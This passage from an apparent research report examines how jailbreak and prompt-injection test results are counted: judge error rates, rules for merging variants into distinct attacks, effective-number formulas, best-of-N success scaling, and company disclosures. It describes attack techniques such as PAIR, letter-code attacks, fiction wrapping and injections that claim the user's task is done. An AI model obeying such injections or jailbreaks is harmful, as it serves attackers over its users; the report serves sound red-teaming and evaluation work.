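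Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The classifier's precision was 83.5%, which would reduce the hypothetical 3,000 to about 2,500. But nearly half the answers in Gao's test were harmful, and precision falls when successes are rarer. The correction makes sense only if precision is measured on a sample from the same run, as Gao recommends.

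The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that four judges did little better than chance. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the judges would do better on a complete run. But published totals are made up of flagged answers like these. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

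### Checking for refusal phrases

According to Mu, early jailbreak studies often used a much simpler judge. They counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method is fast and exactly repeatable, but a model can avoid every listed phrase without giving a useful answer, or apologise and then answer the harmful request in full.

Yu et al. found that such a check caught 34% of successes and wrongly counted 8.8% of failures as successes. Suppose that 1,280 of the 100,000 attempts in the invented report really worked. With these error rates, the phrase check would count about 440 of those successes and about 8,730 failures as jailbreaks. The company would announce about 9,170 jailbreaks instead of 3,000 for the same attacks and answers.

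Small language models used as judges can make a similar mistake. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of answers that the three models had correctly labeled harmful, the models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. The classifier changed its verdict in 0.4% of cases.

### What a report has to disclose

A reader can interpret a total only if the report says how the tester got it. At a minimum, it should give:

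- the number of trials, including failed ones and any intermediate tests
- whether the total counts prompts, templates or requests, and how the tester removed duplicates
- the number of seeds, changes per seed and harmful requests
- the rules for keeping a variant and for ending the run
- the judge's name, exact instructions and measured errors on answers from that run, with the number of answers that people checked.

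Technical details of the target also affect the measured success rate. Beyer et al. ran one attack on one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and got success rates from 71% to 85%, depending on choices such as how they formatted the conversation and how precisely they stored the model's numbers. Without the model's usual system message, the rate was 47%. In a separate comparison of two popular judges on more than five million answers, success rates for some attacks differed by up to 25 percentage points between judges, so Beyer et al. recommend reporting results from more than one judge.

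They also recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defence. For the invented report, the most useful 100 would be a random sample of the 3,000 flagged answers. If 34 of them were real successes, the company could estimate that between about 750 and 1,300 of its flags were real. Finding the successes the judge missed would take much more reading, because only about 250 would be among the 97,000 unflagged answers.

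## Reducing variants to distinct attacks

Suppose someone reads all 3,000 flagged answers in the invented report and finds that 1,000 are real successes. These could still be 1,000 wordings of a single attack. To count distinct attacks, the company needs a rule for when two variants are the same attack. Depending on the rule, the count could be anywhere from one to 1,000.

### Five rules for calling two attacks the same

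The child who wants to stay up late could say any of these:

1. "Everyone in my class stays up until nine on Fridays."
2. "My friends' parents all let them watch the late film."
3. "Dad said I could stay up until nine on Friday."

Counting exact texts gives three attacks. Counting templates also gives three, although it would merge the first sentence with the 999 others from its template. A program that compares meanings would probably pair the first and third sentences, since both are about staying up until nine on Friday. Sorting by technique would pair the first and second, since both appeal to what other families allow. The fifth rule is to ask whether one fix stops both attacks. A parent can stop the first two by deciding to ignore other families' habits, or all three by never negotiating about bedtime.

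| Rule | What it wrongly splits | What it wrongly merges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Two texts that differ by a comma | Almost nothing |
| Template | One technique written as two templates | Variants in which the words in the slots do the real work |
| Closeness of meaning | One technique aimed at two different tasks | Two techniques aimed at the same task |
| Technique | One technique that a detailed scheme lists under two names | Attacks that share a main technique but add different extras |
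| Shared cause | One weakness that needs several partial fixes | Separate weaknesses that one broad fix covers |

Exact text matters most when the defence is a list of blocked texts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to do worse, because AI companies patch widely circulated ones, so they wrote new versions using the same techniques. Their final list of 67 techniques allows more than 100 million variants, even with limits on which techniques can be combined.

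Programs usually compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts get similar lists. He and colleagues point out that details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison. Two injections that use the same technique then look different because one is a request for a bank transfer and the other for a document. A generator can also score well on such a measure without varying its technique. When RL-Hammer, a generator that writes injections, was rewarded for varied attacks, it earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

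Sorting by technique avoids that problem, but the number of techniques depends on who drew up the list. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, while *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses 17 mechanisms in eight categories. A company that reports "attacks from 12 techniques" therefore has to say which list it used. The MLCommons benchmark also classifies each attack only by its dominant mechanism, so it groups together attacks that share a main technique but have different secondary ones. Timm et al. instead describe each attack as a set of techniques, which records the secondary ones too.

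Even an imperfect list can help defenders. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that text matching fails because attackers can express one intent in many ways. It cites an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues in which a taxonomy of techniques raised jailbreak detection from 65.9% to 78.0%.

### Crashes and bugs

Fuzzers for ordinary software save the inputs that crash a program and automatically try to remove duplicates. Programmers eventually fix the bugs, which gives software testers a way to check their sorting rules that people who test language models mostly lack.

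AFL, a widely used fuzzer, tracks the jumps a program makes from one piece of code to another. It counts a crash as unique if the run contains a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacks a jump that all earlier crashes had. Other tools compare call stacks, the lists of functions that were running when the program crashed. They usually compare only the three to five most recent. If two different functions call the same faulty code, comparing the last three functions may correctly count one bug, while comparing the last five counts two. Comparing only the last two might merge this bug with an unrelated one.

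Klees et al. (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how far off these rules were for one program, cxxfilt, which makes certain names in compiled code readable again. They ran AFL and a modified version called AFLFast on an old release, in 24-hour runs, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that counted as unique under AFL's rule. They then built all 812 versions that came from years of later changes to the program's source code, and ran every crashing input on each one. If an input stopped crashing the program at some version, they attributed the crash to the bug that version fixed. They also read each fix to see whether it repaired more than one bug, and split one large update into five.

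The crashes came from nine bugs, apart from about 100 inputs that still crashed the latest version or whose fix nobody could explain. AFL's rule overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Grouping by call stack gave 595 groups, still 66 times the number of bugs, and about 16% of those groups contained crashes from more than one bug. One bug caused only two crashes, and both had call stacks that other bugs also produced. A tester who kept one crash per call stack could have discarded both and missed that bug.

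Three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three, but no run found all nine. The number of crashes in a run was at best weakly related to the number of bugs it found. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

These results all come from one program, and Klees et al. leave open whether other programs behave the same way. But the overcount is so large that a few mistakes in assigning crashes to bugs would not change the conclusion.

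Both errors also occur in firmware, the software built into devices such as door locks and defibrillators. In *FirmReBugger*, Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) show how one bug can look like two when a hardware signal interrupts the program at slightly different moments, which changes the call stack. They also describe two bugs in a program called Gateway that damage the same stored value. Both make the program crash at the same place, so a rule based on crash location counts them as one.

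For their benchmark, Duong et al. wrote down the exact conditions that confirm each of 313 known bugs in 61 programs. A tool replays the fuzzer's saved inputs to see which conditions they meet, so nobody has to guess the bug from the crash. This works well for comparing fuzzers, and they used it on nine, but it can't recognise a bug that nobody has described yet.

When nobody has a list of known bugs, testers can still group crashes by the patches that stop them. This method assumes, as *FuzzerAid* (2022) states, that if an input crashes a program before a patch but not after it, the input triggers the bug that the patch fixed. Similarly, the first test in an older edition of MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* is whether flaws can be fixed independently. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and fix flaws, teams lost points for duplicates. According to *SoK*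 (2026), a review of the contest, four teams' systems computed the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash. Another entrant, described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), compared crash locations first, then used three language models to check for duplicates, treating two crashes as the same if at least two of the models agreed.

### What could play the part of a patch

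A good software patch changes a few lines of code and leaves the rest of the program alone, but a language model has no equivalent lines to change. A developer can adjust a filter, add a small trained component, alter the model's internal signals while it runs, or retrain the whole model, and any of these fixes can be narrow or broad. The number of distinct attacks depends on how broad the fix is, ranging from one per variant if the fix blocks a single exact text to one in total if it refuses every request.

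The rule therefore makes sense only if the fix must leave ordinary use intact. *PatchBench* (2026) tests this for fixes that alter a model's internal signals. It starts with 400 jailbreaks that people have confirmed work on the model being repaired, since a jailbreak the model already refuses needs no fix. After the repair, it checks whether paraphrases, reformatted versions and translations of the jailbreak have also stopped working, and whether the model still answers harmless prompts that look similar.

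Even a small fix can merge attacks that have little in common. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a model on which jailbreaks succeeded for all 100 sampled requests. With a small trained add-on, none succeeded. The attacks included both persuasive prose and character strings found by optimisation. The one-fix rule would count them all as one attack, caused by the model's lack of safety training. That's a fair description of the original model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what weaknesses remain in a model that already has such training.

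A more useful test of whether two variants, A and B, are distinct attacks might be to train a defence on A alone, check that it still allows ordinary requests, and measure how much less often B works. The answer would be a matter of degree, and it could depend on which variant the defence is trained on, because training on an elaborate attack may stop a simple one without the reverse being true.

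### Finding techniques automatically

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues used a language model to break jailbreaks down into recurring techniques. He et al. adapted their method, called dictionary learning, to injections.

1. A language model reads each successful injection and writes down every technique it finds, with an explanation that leaves out details of the task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
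3. A program looks for a small dictionary of patterns from which it can rebuild all the explanations, using only a few patterns for each.
4. A language model names the patterns, and the program merges near-duplicates.

One pattern He et al. found is to pretend that the user's task is finished and then give new instructions. Another is to disguise the instruction as an item on a to-do list. A single injection can use both.

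The third step minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where X holds the explanations, D holds the dictionary and Γ records how much of each pattern goes into each explanation. The first term grows when the rebuilt explanations differ from the originals. The second grows when they use many patterns, and α sets how much that matters.

Testers can use a dictionary from an older collection to estimate how novel an attack is. The program finds the patterns that best match the attack, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely those patterns explain it. He et al. convert this rating to a score between 0 and 1. The score should be close to 1 for a known attack with different punctuation and close to 0 for an attack with an entirely new technique.

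But the scale is uneven. He et al. instruct the grading model to rate an attack 2 if the known patterns cover between 30% and 75% of its components, and to lower the rating further if a critical component is missing. A rating of 2 becomes a score of 0.25, so an attack could get that score even if nearly three quarters of it is familiar. He et al. also haven't checked the grader against human judgements. And the size of the dictionary isn't a count of the techniques that exist, because He et al. set it themselves, choosing 32 patterns after considering 16, 32 and 64.

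### The effective number of distinct attacks

All of these rules end in a yes or no, or in a degree of similarity. The effective number of distinct attacks turns such similarities into a single figure:

effective number = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw)

Here w gives each variant a weight, and R is a table of the similarity between every pair of variants, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The term wᵀRw is the sum of each pair's weights multiplied together and by their similarity, counting each pair in both orders and each variant with itself. For 1,000 equally weighted variants, the formula gives 1,000 if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are all identical. Timm and colleagues use it to correct for near-duplicates when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak.

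Now take the 1,000 real successes from the invented report. Suppose that 900 use one technique and that five other techniques account for 20 each. Give every variant a weight of 1, and set the similarity to 1 for variants with the same technique and 0 for all others. Then

wᵀRw = 900² + 5 × 20² = 812,000

effective number = 1,000² / 812,000 ≈ 1.23.

Other ways of measuring similarity give very different answers for the same 1,000 variants.

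| Similarity between two different variants | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 if they share a template, otherwise 0 | 34 |
| 0.5 if they share a technique, otherwise 0 | 2.46 |
| 1 if they share a technique, otherwise 0 | 1.23 |
| 1 if they share a technique, otherwise ⅓ | 1.14 |
| Always 1, because one fix stops them all | 1 |

(The second row assumes that the main technique came from 30 templates with 30 variants each, and every other technique from one template.)

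The fifth row could easily arise by accident. Timm et al. measure similarity by dividing the number of techniques that two attacks share by the number that appear in either. If every attack in the invented report also asked the model to play a character, two attacks with different main techniques would share one technique out of three, for a similarity of ⅓. Timm et al. avoid this by first removing any technique that appears in every attack, which would bring the result back to 1.23.

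The weights matter just as much. Suppose each of the main technique's 900 variants works on 1% of harmful requests, and each of the other 100 variants works on 50%. With these rates as weights, the main technique has a total weight of 9 and the others have 10 each, so the effective number is 59² / 581 ≈ 5.99. Someone who cares about reliable jailbreaks would count almost six distinct attacks in the same collection.

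A report should give the plain number of techniques next to the effective number, because the effective number can drop while every technique still works. If a generator found 20 variants of each of six techniques, the effective number would be 6. If it then found 880 more variants of the first technique, the effective number would drop to 1.23, even though all six still work. In the cxxfilt crashes, grouping by bug gives an effective number of about 2.6 because three bugs caused nearly all the crashes, but programmers still had nine bugs to fix.

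*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a related measure, 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the techniques' shares. This measure gives rare techniques somewhat more influence and equals 1.63 for the invented report. The paper also has a real collection that is almost as lopsided as the invented one. GPT-4o sorted 248 attacks from one trained attacker into a list of 35 tactics, and 214 of the attacks wrapped the harmful request in a detailed story. The formula with weights of 1 gives that collection an effective number of about 1.3.

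### PIPETTE and the larger collection

He et al. compared two injection generators and found that training a model on the more successful generator's injections made it less robust than training it on the other's. The generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the same models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks then succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

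He et al. repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Supervised training taught it to copy what the original model did when there was no injection. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the best attack hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE, He et al.'s own generator.

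| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's but gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, all except supervised training of Qwen3-4B. In two of the four settings, though, the defences differed by only one task. The two Llama-8B settings are also weak evidence about the effect of size, because PISmith's collection was only 7% larger there (1,783 against 1,671).

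Most of the evidence is therefore the gap between 19 and 11 tasks, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls the test small. With 40 tasks, chance could produce a gap that wide in roughly one in ten comparisons. The tasks also weren't typical. Two of the attack methods needed around 250 tries per task, so He et al. chose 40 tasks on which simpler attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

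Training on RL-Hammer's collection may also have increased resistance partly by making the model get less done. After reinforcement learning, the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on that collection finished 53 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the copy trained on PISmith's finished 59.

He et al. tested whether repetition could explain the gap by building a new dictionary after every 25 training steps of each generator, using all the injections collected so far. They scored how well each dictionary explained an unfamiliar attack method called ChatInject. If a generator kept finding relevant techniques, the score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two dictionaries. A growing collection can't lose techniques, so the fall must come from the measurement. He et al. suggest that repeated techniques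 crowded out the others when the program fitted the dictionary.

PIPETTE pays its generator extra for working injections that the current dictionary explains badly:

extra reward = 1 − score if the injection works, and 0 if it doesn't.

PIPETTE's scores on ChatInject reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and its injections gave the best defence in all four settings. This supports the idea that variety matters, but PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three collections gave the best defence, but under reinforcement learning the second largest gave the worst. He et al. note that the generators also sampled attacks differently.

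The complete PIPETTE system adds a second stage, in which the model learns to check that each action serves the user's request. On three models with this protection, two kinds of search, each making about 250 tries per task, hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. The stronger search had hijacked between 17.5% and 92.5% on the unprotected versions. Qwen3-4B finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 65% compared with 62%, so its resistance to injections didn't come from refusing tasks.

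### When more variants help

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, found a large benefit from generating more variants. They imagined a developer who finds one working jailbreak and wants to quickly block others like it. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they took one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They used the imitations to train a filter that checks what users send to a model.

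Attacks got past the best filter and succeeded 12% of the time on average without the imitations, and about 1.3% of the time with all 1,000 per strategy. When Peng et al. had fewer imitations, they repeated the examples so that the filter always trained on the same number of texts. The improvement therefore came from new wordings and requests, not more training. Peng et al. also set the filter to block about as many inputs as before, so it couldn't improve just by blocking more.

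The 12% and 1.3% include attacks that changed the strategy somewhat. For instance, the filter was trained on requests in simple letter-shift ciphers and number codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Trained on one example per strategy, the filter reduced the success of these altered attacks by about 94%, compared with more than 99% for attacks of the kind it had seen.

Two simpler filters, one that searches for text patterns and one that compares embeddings, gained less, only about halving the attack success rate as the number of imitations grew. A defence that adds a protective instruction to the user's prompt barely improved. All these results come from models that are now several generations old.

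These findings fit with PIPETTE's if extra variants mainly help against techniques that the collection already contains. Peng et al. gave all six strategies the same number of imitations and tested the filter on those strategies or close relatives. He et al. tested with attack methods that the generators had not used, so a missing technique could matter more than thousands of extra wordings. Peng et al. also trained a separate filter, while He et al. trained the model itself, so this explanation is a guess until one experiment varies both the number of techniques and the number of variants.

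If it is right, the developer of the chatbot in the invented report should probably generate several hundred variants of each of the five techniques that have only 20, and look for a seventh technique, instead of generating another 900 variants of the main one.

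## How success depends on the number of attempts

The best argument for caring about the number of variants is that each one gives an attacker another try. An attacker needs only one success, so someone with enough variants may break even a model that almost always refuses. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in the injection contest, and every model failed at least once.

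### Ten tries at 5% each

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Ten variants that each work 5% of the time give 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, and a hundred give more than 99%.

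Real variants are often far from independent. Suppose ten variants each get answers to five out of 100 harmful requests. An attacker who tries all ten gets answers to only 5% of the requests if the variants all work on the same five, but 50% if each works on a different five. The formula's 40% applies when variants overlap only by chance. For ten wordings of one argument, the figure will probably be closer to 5%.

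The invented report has the same problem. Suppose again that the company tried 1,000 templates on 100 requests, and that all 3,000 flagged successes are real. The average template then works on 3% of requests. If the successes were independent, the 1,000 templates would almost certainly get an answer to every request, but all 3,000 successes could also come from three requests that the chatbot answers whatever the template.

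### When some requests are harder than others

Even independent attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts if some requests are harder than others. The first two columns of results below are for two invented models, A and B, which both fail on 5% of single attempts. On model A, every request has a 5% chance of working per attempt. On model B, half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half never work. The last column has real figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

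| Attempts | Invented model A | Invented model B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 63% |

If every target had been equally hard to attack, attackers would have succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The first prediction is close to the actual rate, but the second is far too high, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

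Chouldechova and colleagues found that the spread of difficulty across requests can change while the average stays the same. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, sending each request 49 times per setting. One of the settings was temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. A tester who measured only single answers would have missed most of this change.

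### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Trying every request thousands of times is expensive, so several researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduce a method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, this gives

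share of requests still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. If a tester has already made n attempts per request, the most accurate version of SABER uses the measured result and needs only α:

unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n / N)^α.

For example, suppose 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, the share would be 40% × 0.1^0.3 ≈ 20%, and after 10,000 it would be 10%. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves what is left. (Feng et al. at one point describe a small α as the case where risk grows quickly. Their formula implies the opposite, since a smaller α makes the unbroken share shrink more slowly.)

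The tests of SABER used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a worst error of about 6 points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points on average. It assumed that each request would keep succeeding at the rate seen in the first 100 attempts, so it predicted that a request with no successes in those attempts would never succeed.

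The number of attempts can also change which attack succeeds most often. On GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals worked less often on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that attackers add to a request. By 15 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on more requests. After 1,000, they had worked on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Many crude variants together can therefore be more dangerous than their success rate per attempt suggests.

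Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that attacks sometimes succeed much faster than this. They give two formulas for the share still unbroken after k attempts:

slow case: C × k^(−ν)

fast case: C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here ν plays the same role as α in SABER. The slow case arises when some requests have almost no chance of working, so a few still fail after many attempts. The fast case arises when every request has at least some minimum chance of working on each attempt. If that minimum were 1%, fewer than one request in 20,000 would fail on all of 1,000 attempts.

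Halder et al. found the slow pattern when they sent plain harmful requests to Llama and OLMo models, and the fast pattern when they added text that a program had optimised to break the model. They call this prompt injection, but this report counts it as a jailbreak because the user sends the text. The attack's strength relative to the model seems to matter. Under attack, the small Llama-3.2-3B clearly did not follow the slow pattern, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 roughly followed it.

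In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both formulas. He attacked two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 variants of each. The slow formula assumes a constant exponent, but the exponent he measured rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred.

Biroli also suspects that the fast pattern comes from using too few requests. Once the hardest request on a list is nearly the only one left unbroken, the remaining curve is just that request's (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. When Biroli used smaller random selections from the 400 requests, the fast pattern began after fewer attempts, as it should if this explanation is right. Some weak models may still have a real minimum, but a test on a short list can't distinguish that from the effect of using too few requests.

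His own model describes each target with five numbers. It was fitted to at most 100 variants per request and predicted the share still unbroken at up to 10,000 variants to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. SABER's curve was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. The two methods were equally accurate on the smaller model up to about 300 attempts.

When people checked the answers that Biroli's main judge had flagged as harmful on the smaller model, they agreed with only 14% of the flags. But his predictions were about as accurate with a stricter judge whose flags were right 79% of the time. A bigger limitation is that most of his variants came from adding random noise to the numbers that represent a request inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a hosted chatbot, though he reports that variants with scrambled characters follow the same pattern. Predicting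 the results of 1,000 attempts from 100 looks reasonable for attacks that make the same kind of random change each time, but predicting 100,000 from 100 doesn't, and none of these formulas covers an attacker who learns from failures.

Biroli also sent each variant many times. At first, repeating a variant works about as well as trying a new one, so 100 variants sent twice each are roughly as effective as 200 sent once. By his estimates, repeating a variant starts to help less after about six tries on the smaller model and eight or nine on the larger. For this kind of attack, the number of tries therefore matters more than the number of different texts, and a report that gives only the number of texts could understate how many attempts the tester made.

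### How much the extra variants cover

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures for attacks that come in several versions. Variant sensitivity compares the best version with the average one:

variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

It is 0 if all versions work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version works.

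Suppose four variants work on 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of requests. The mean is 25%, so the sensitivity is (60 − 25) / 60 ≈ 0.58. If the three weaker variants work only on requests that the best one covers, the union coverage is 60%. If no two variants work on the same request, it is 60 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 100%. If the variants are independent, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 74%. The four success rates are the same in all three cases, so a tester has to record which requests each variant worked on to find the union coverage.

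Maple et al. tried two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting a request after seeing the target's answers. They tried nine versions of PAIR, combining three sets of instructions for the attacking model with limits of one, two or three rounds. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 versions of this attack.

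| Attack and target | Best version | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

In every row, the extra versions worked on many requests that the best one failed on. The PAIR results are surprisingly close to what independent attempts would give. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions worked on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If the attempts were independent, the combined rate would be 49%, and the measured rate was 48%. With three rounds, the predicted rate was 93% and the measured rate was 88%. This is good evidence that variants can count as separate attempts when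 they use different kinds of persuasion.

This doesn't show that the different instructions were necessary, because Maple et al. ran each version once per request, and some of the extra coverage may come from trying again. Running the best version three times would have been a useful comparison.

Both measures also depend on which variants the tester includes. Adding six useless variants to the example above would raise the sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.83 without changing the danger. By Maple et al.'s definition, the best "code" on Mistral-7B left all 26 letters unchanged, so those requests were in plain English. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how well secret codes work, since the best variant that changed any letters worked on only 28% of requests.

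### What trying again does by itself

Chouldechova et al. sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 harmful requests 50 times, without changing the wording, at a high temperature. Their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The requests came from Chu et al.'s comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that many of those jailbreaks worked no better than repeating the original request.

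Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent one model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a larger language model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read answers and, using informal criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%.

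Some of the answers counted in the 100% were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Even so, 42% or 50% is well above zero, and no jailbreak was involved. On this model, 1,000 working variants would mean little if 1,000 copies of the plain request worked equally well. Nguyen et al. therefore recommend giving unchanged requests the same number of tries as the attack. In the invented report, that would mean sending each of the 100 requests 1,000 times without a template.

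### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova et al. set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates describe the same sort of thing. Doctors wouldn't compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures what the tester wants to know.

They found that a well-known paper did not meet the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack got 392 answers to each request, and a program picked the most promising one. The second got only one answer to each request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the difference in success rates may come more from the number of tries than from the attacks themselves.

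Nguyen et al. show that changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them, and DeepInception, which wraps requests in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32%. But rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one try. When the researchers gave DeepInception five tries and cut rewriting to one search of five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Five independent tries at 32% would have given 85%, so DeepInception's tries also tended to succeed on the same requests. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, because the researchers ran each test only once on 50 requests and rewriting lost starting points as well as tries, but a fall from 64% to 16% is too large to dismiss as chance.

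The second condition can fail because the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests in the set of 160 on the first try with no jailbreak. Chouldechova et al. found that the requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of ten requests about political activities. We learn nothing about danger by counting variants that get such answers.

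A comparison of success rates can also be misleading because the judge may make more errors for one model or attack than for another. Nguyen et al. tested translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, this had the highest success rate of eight attacks (96%) when judged by a refusal-phrase check, but the lowest (2.7%) when judged by the larger language model. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English.

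### One success or ten in a row

All these rates count a request as broken after one success. Someone who wants to share a jailbreak or build it into a program may care more about whether it works every time. If a variant works half the time, an attacker who sends it ten times gets at least one success in 99.9% of cases but ten successes in only 0.1%.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report that success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to succeed repeatedly, though their detailed results for this test show drops of 12 to 24 points. They asked the judge for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". PAIR's success rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict every time, the drop disappeared. The drop therefore came entirely from the judge's inconsistency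 and is little evidence of whether the target would give another harmful answer.

A separate test did ask the target again. During the attack, Monteuuis et al. kept a jailbreak only if ten answers in a row counted as harmful, and this raised the final success rate under the strict rule by 12 to 30 points. So a tester can find variants that work reliably, but has to select for them. A list of variants that each worked once, like the 3,000 in the invented report, probably includes many that would fail on a second try. (These tests used very few requests, and in at least one of them a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points.)

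### What AI companies report

AI companies don't use one standard number of attempts. Anthropic gives the most detail, in the system cards it publishes with new models. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated results by product type, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from July 2026. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded.

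| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
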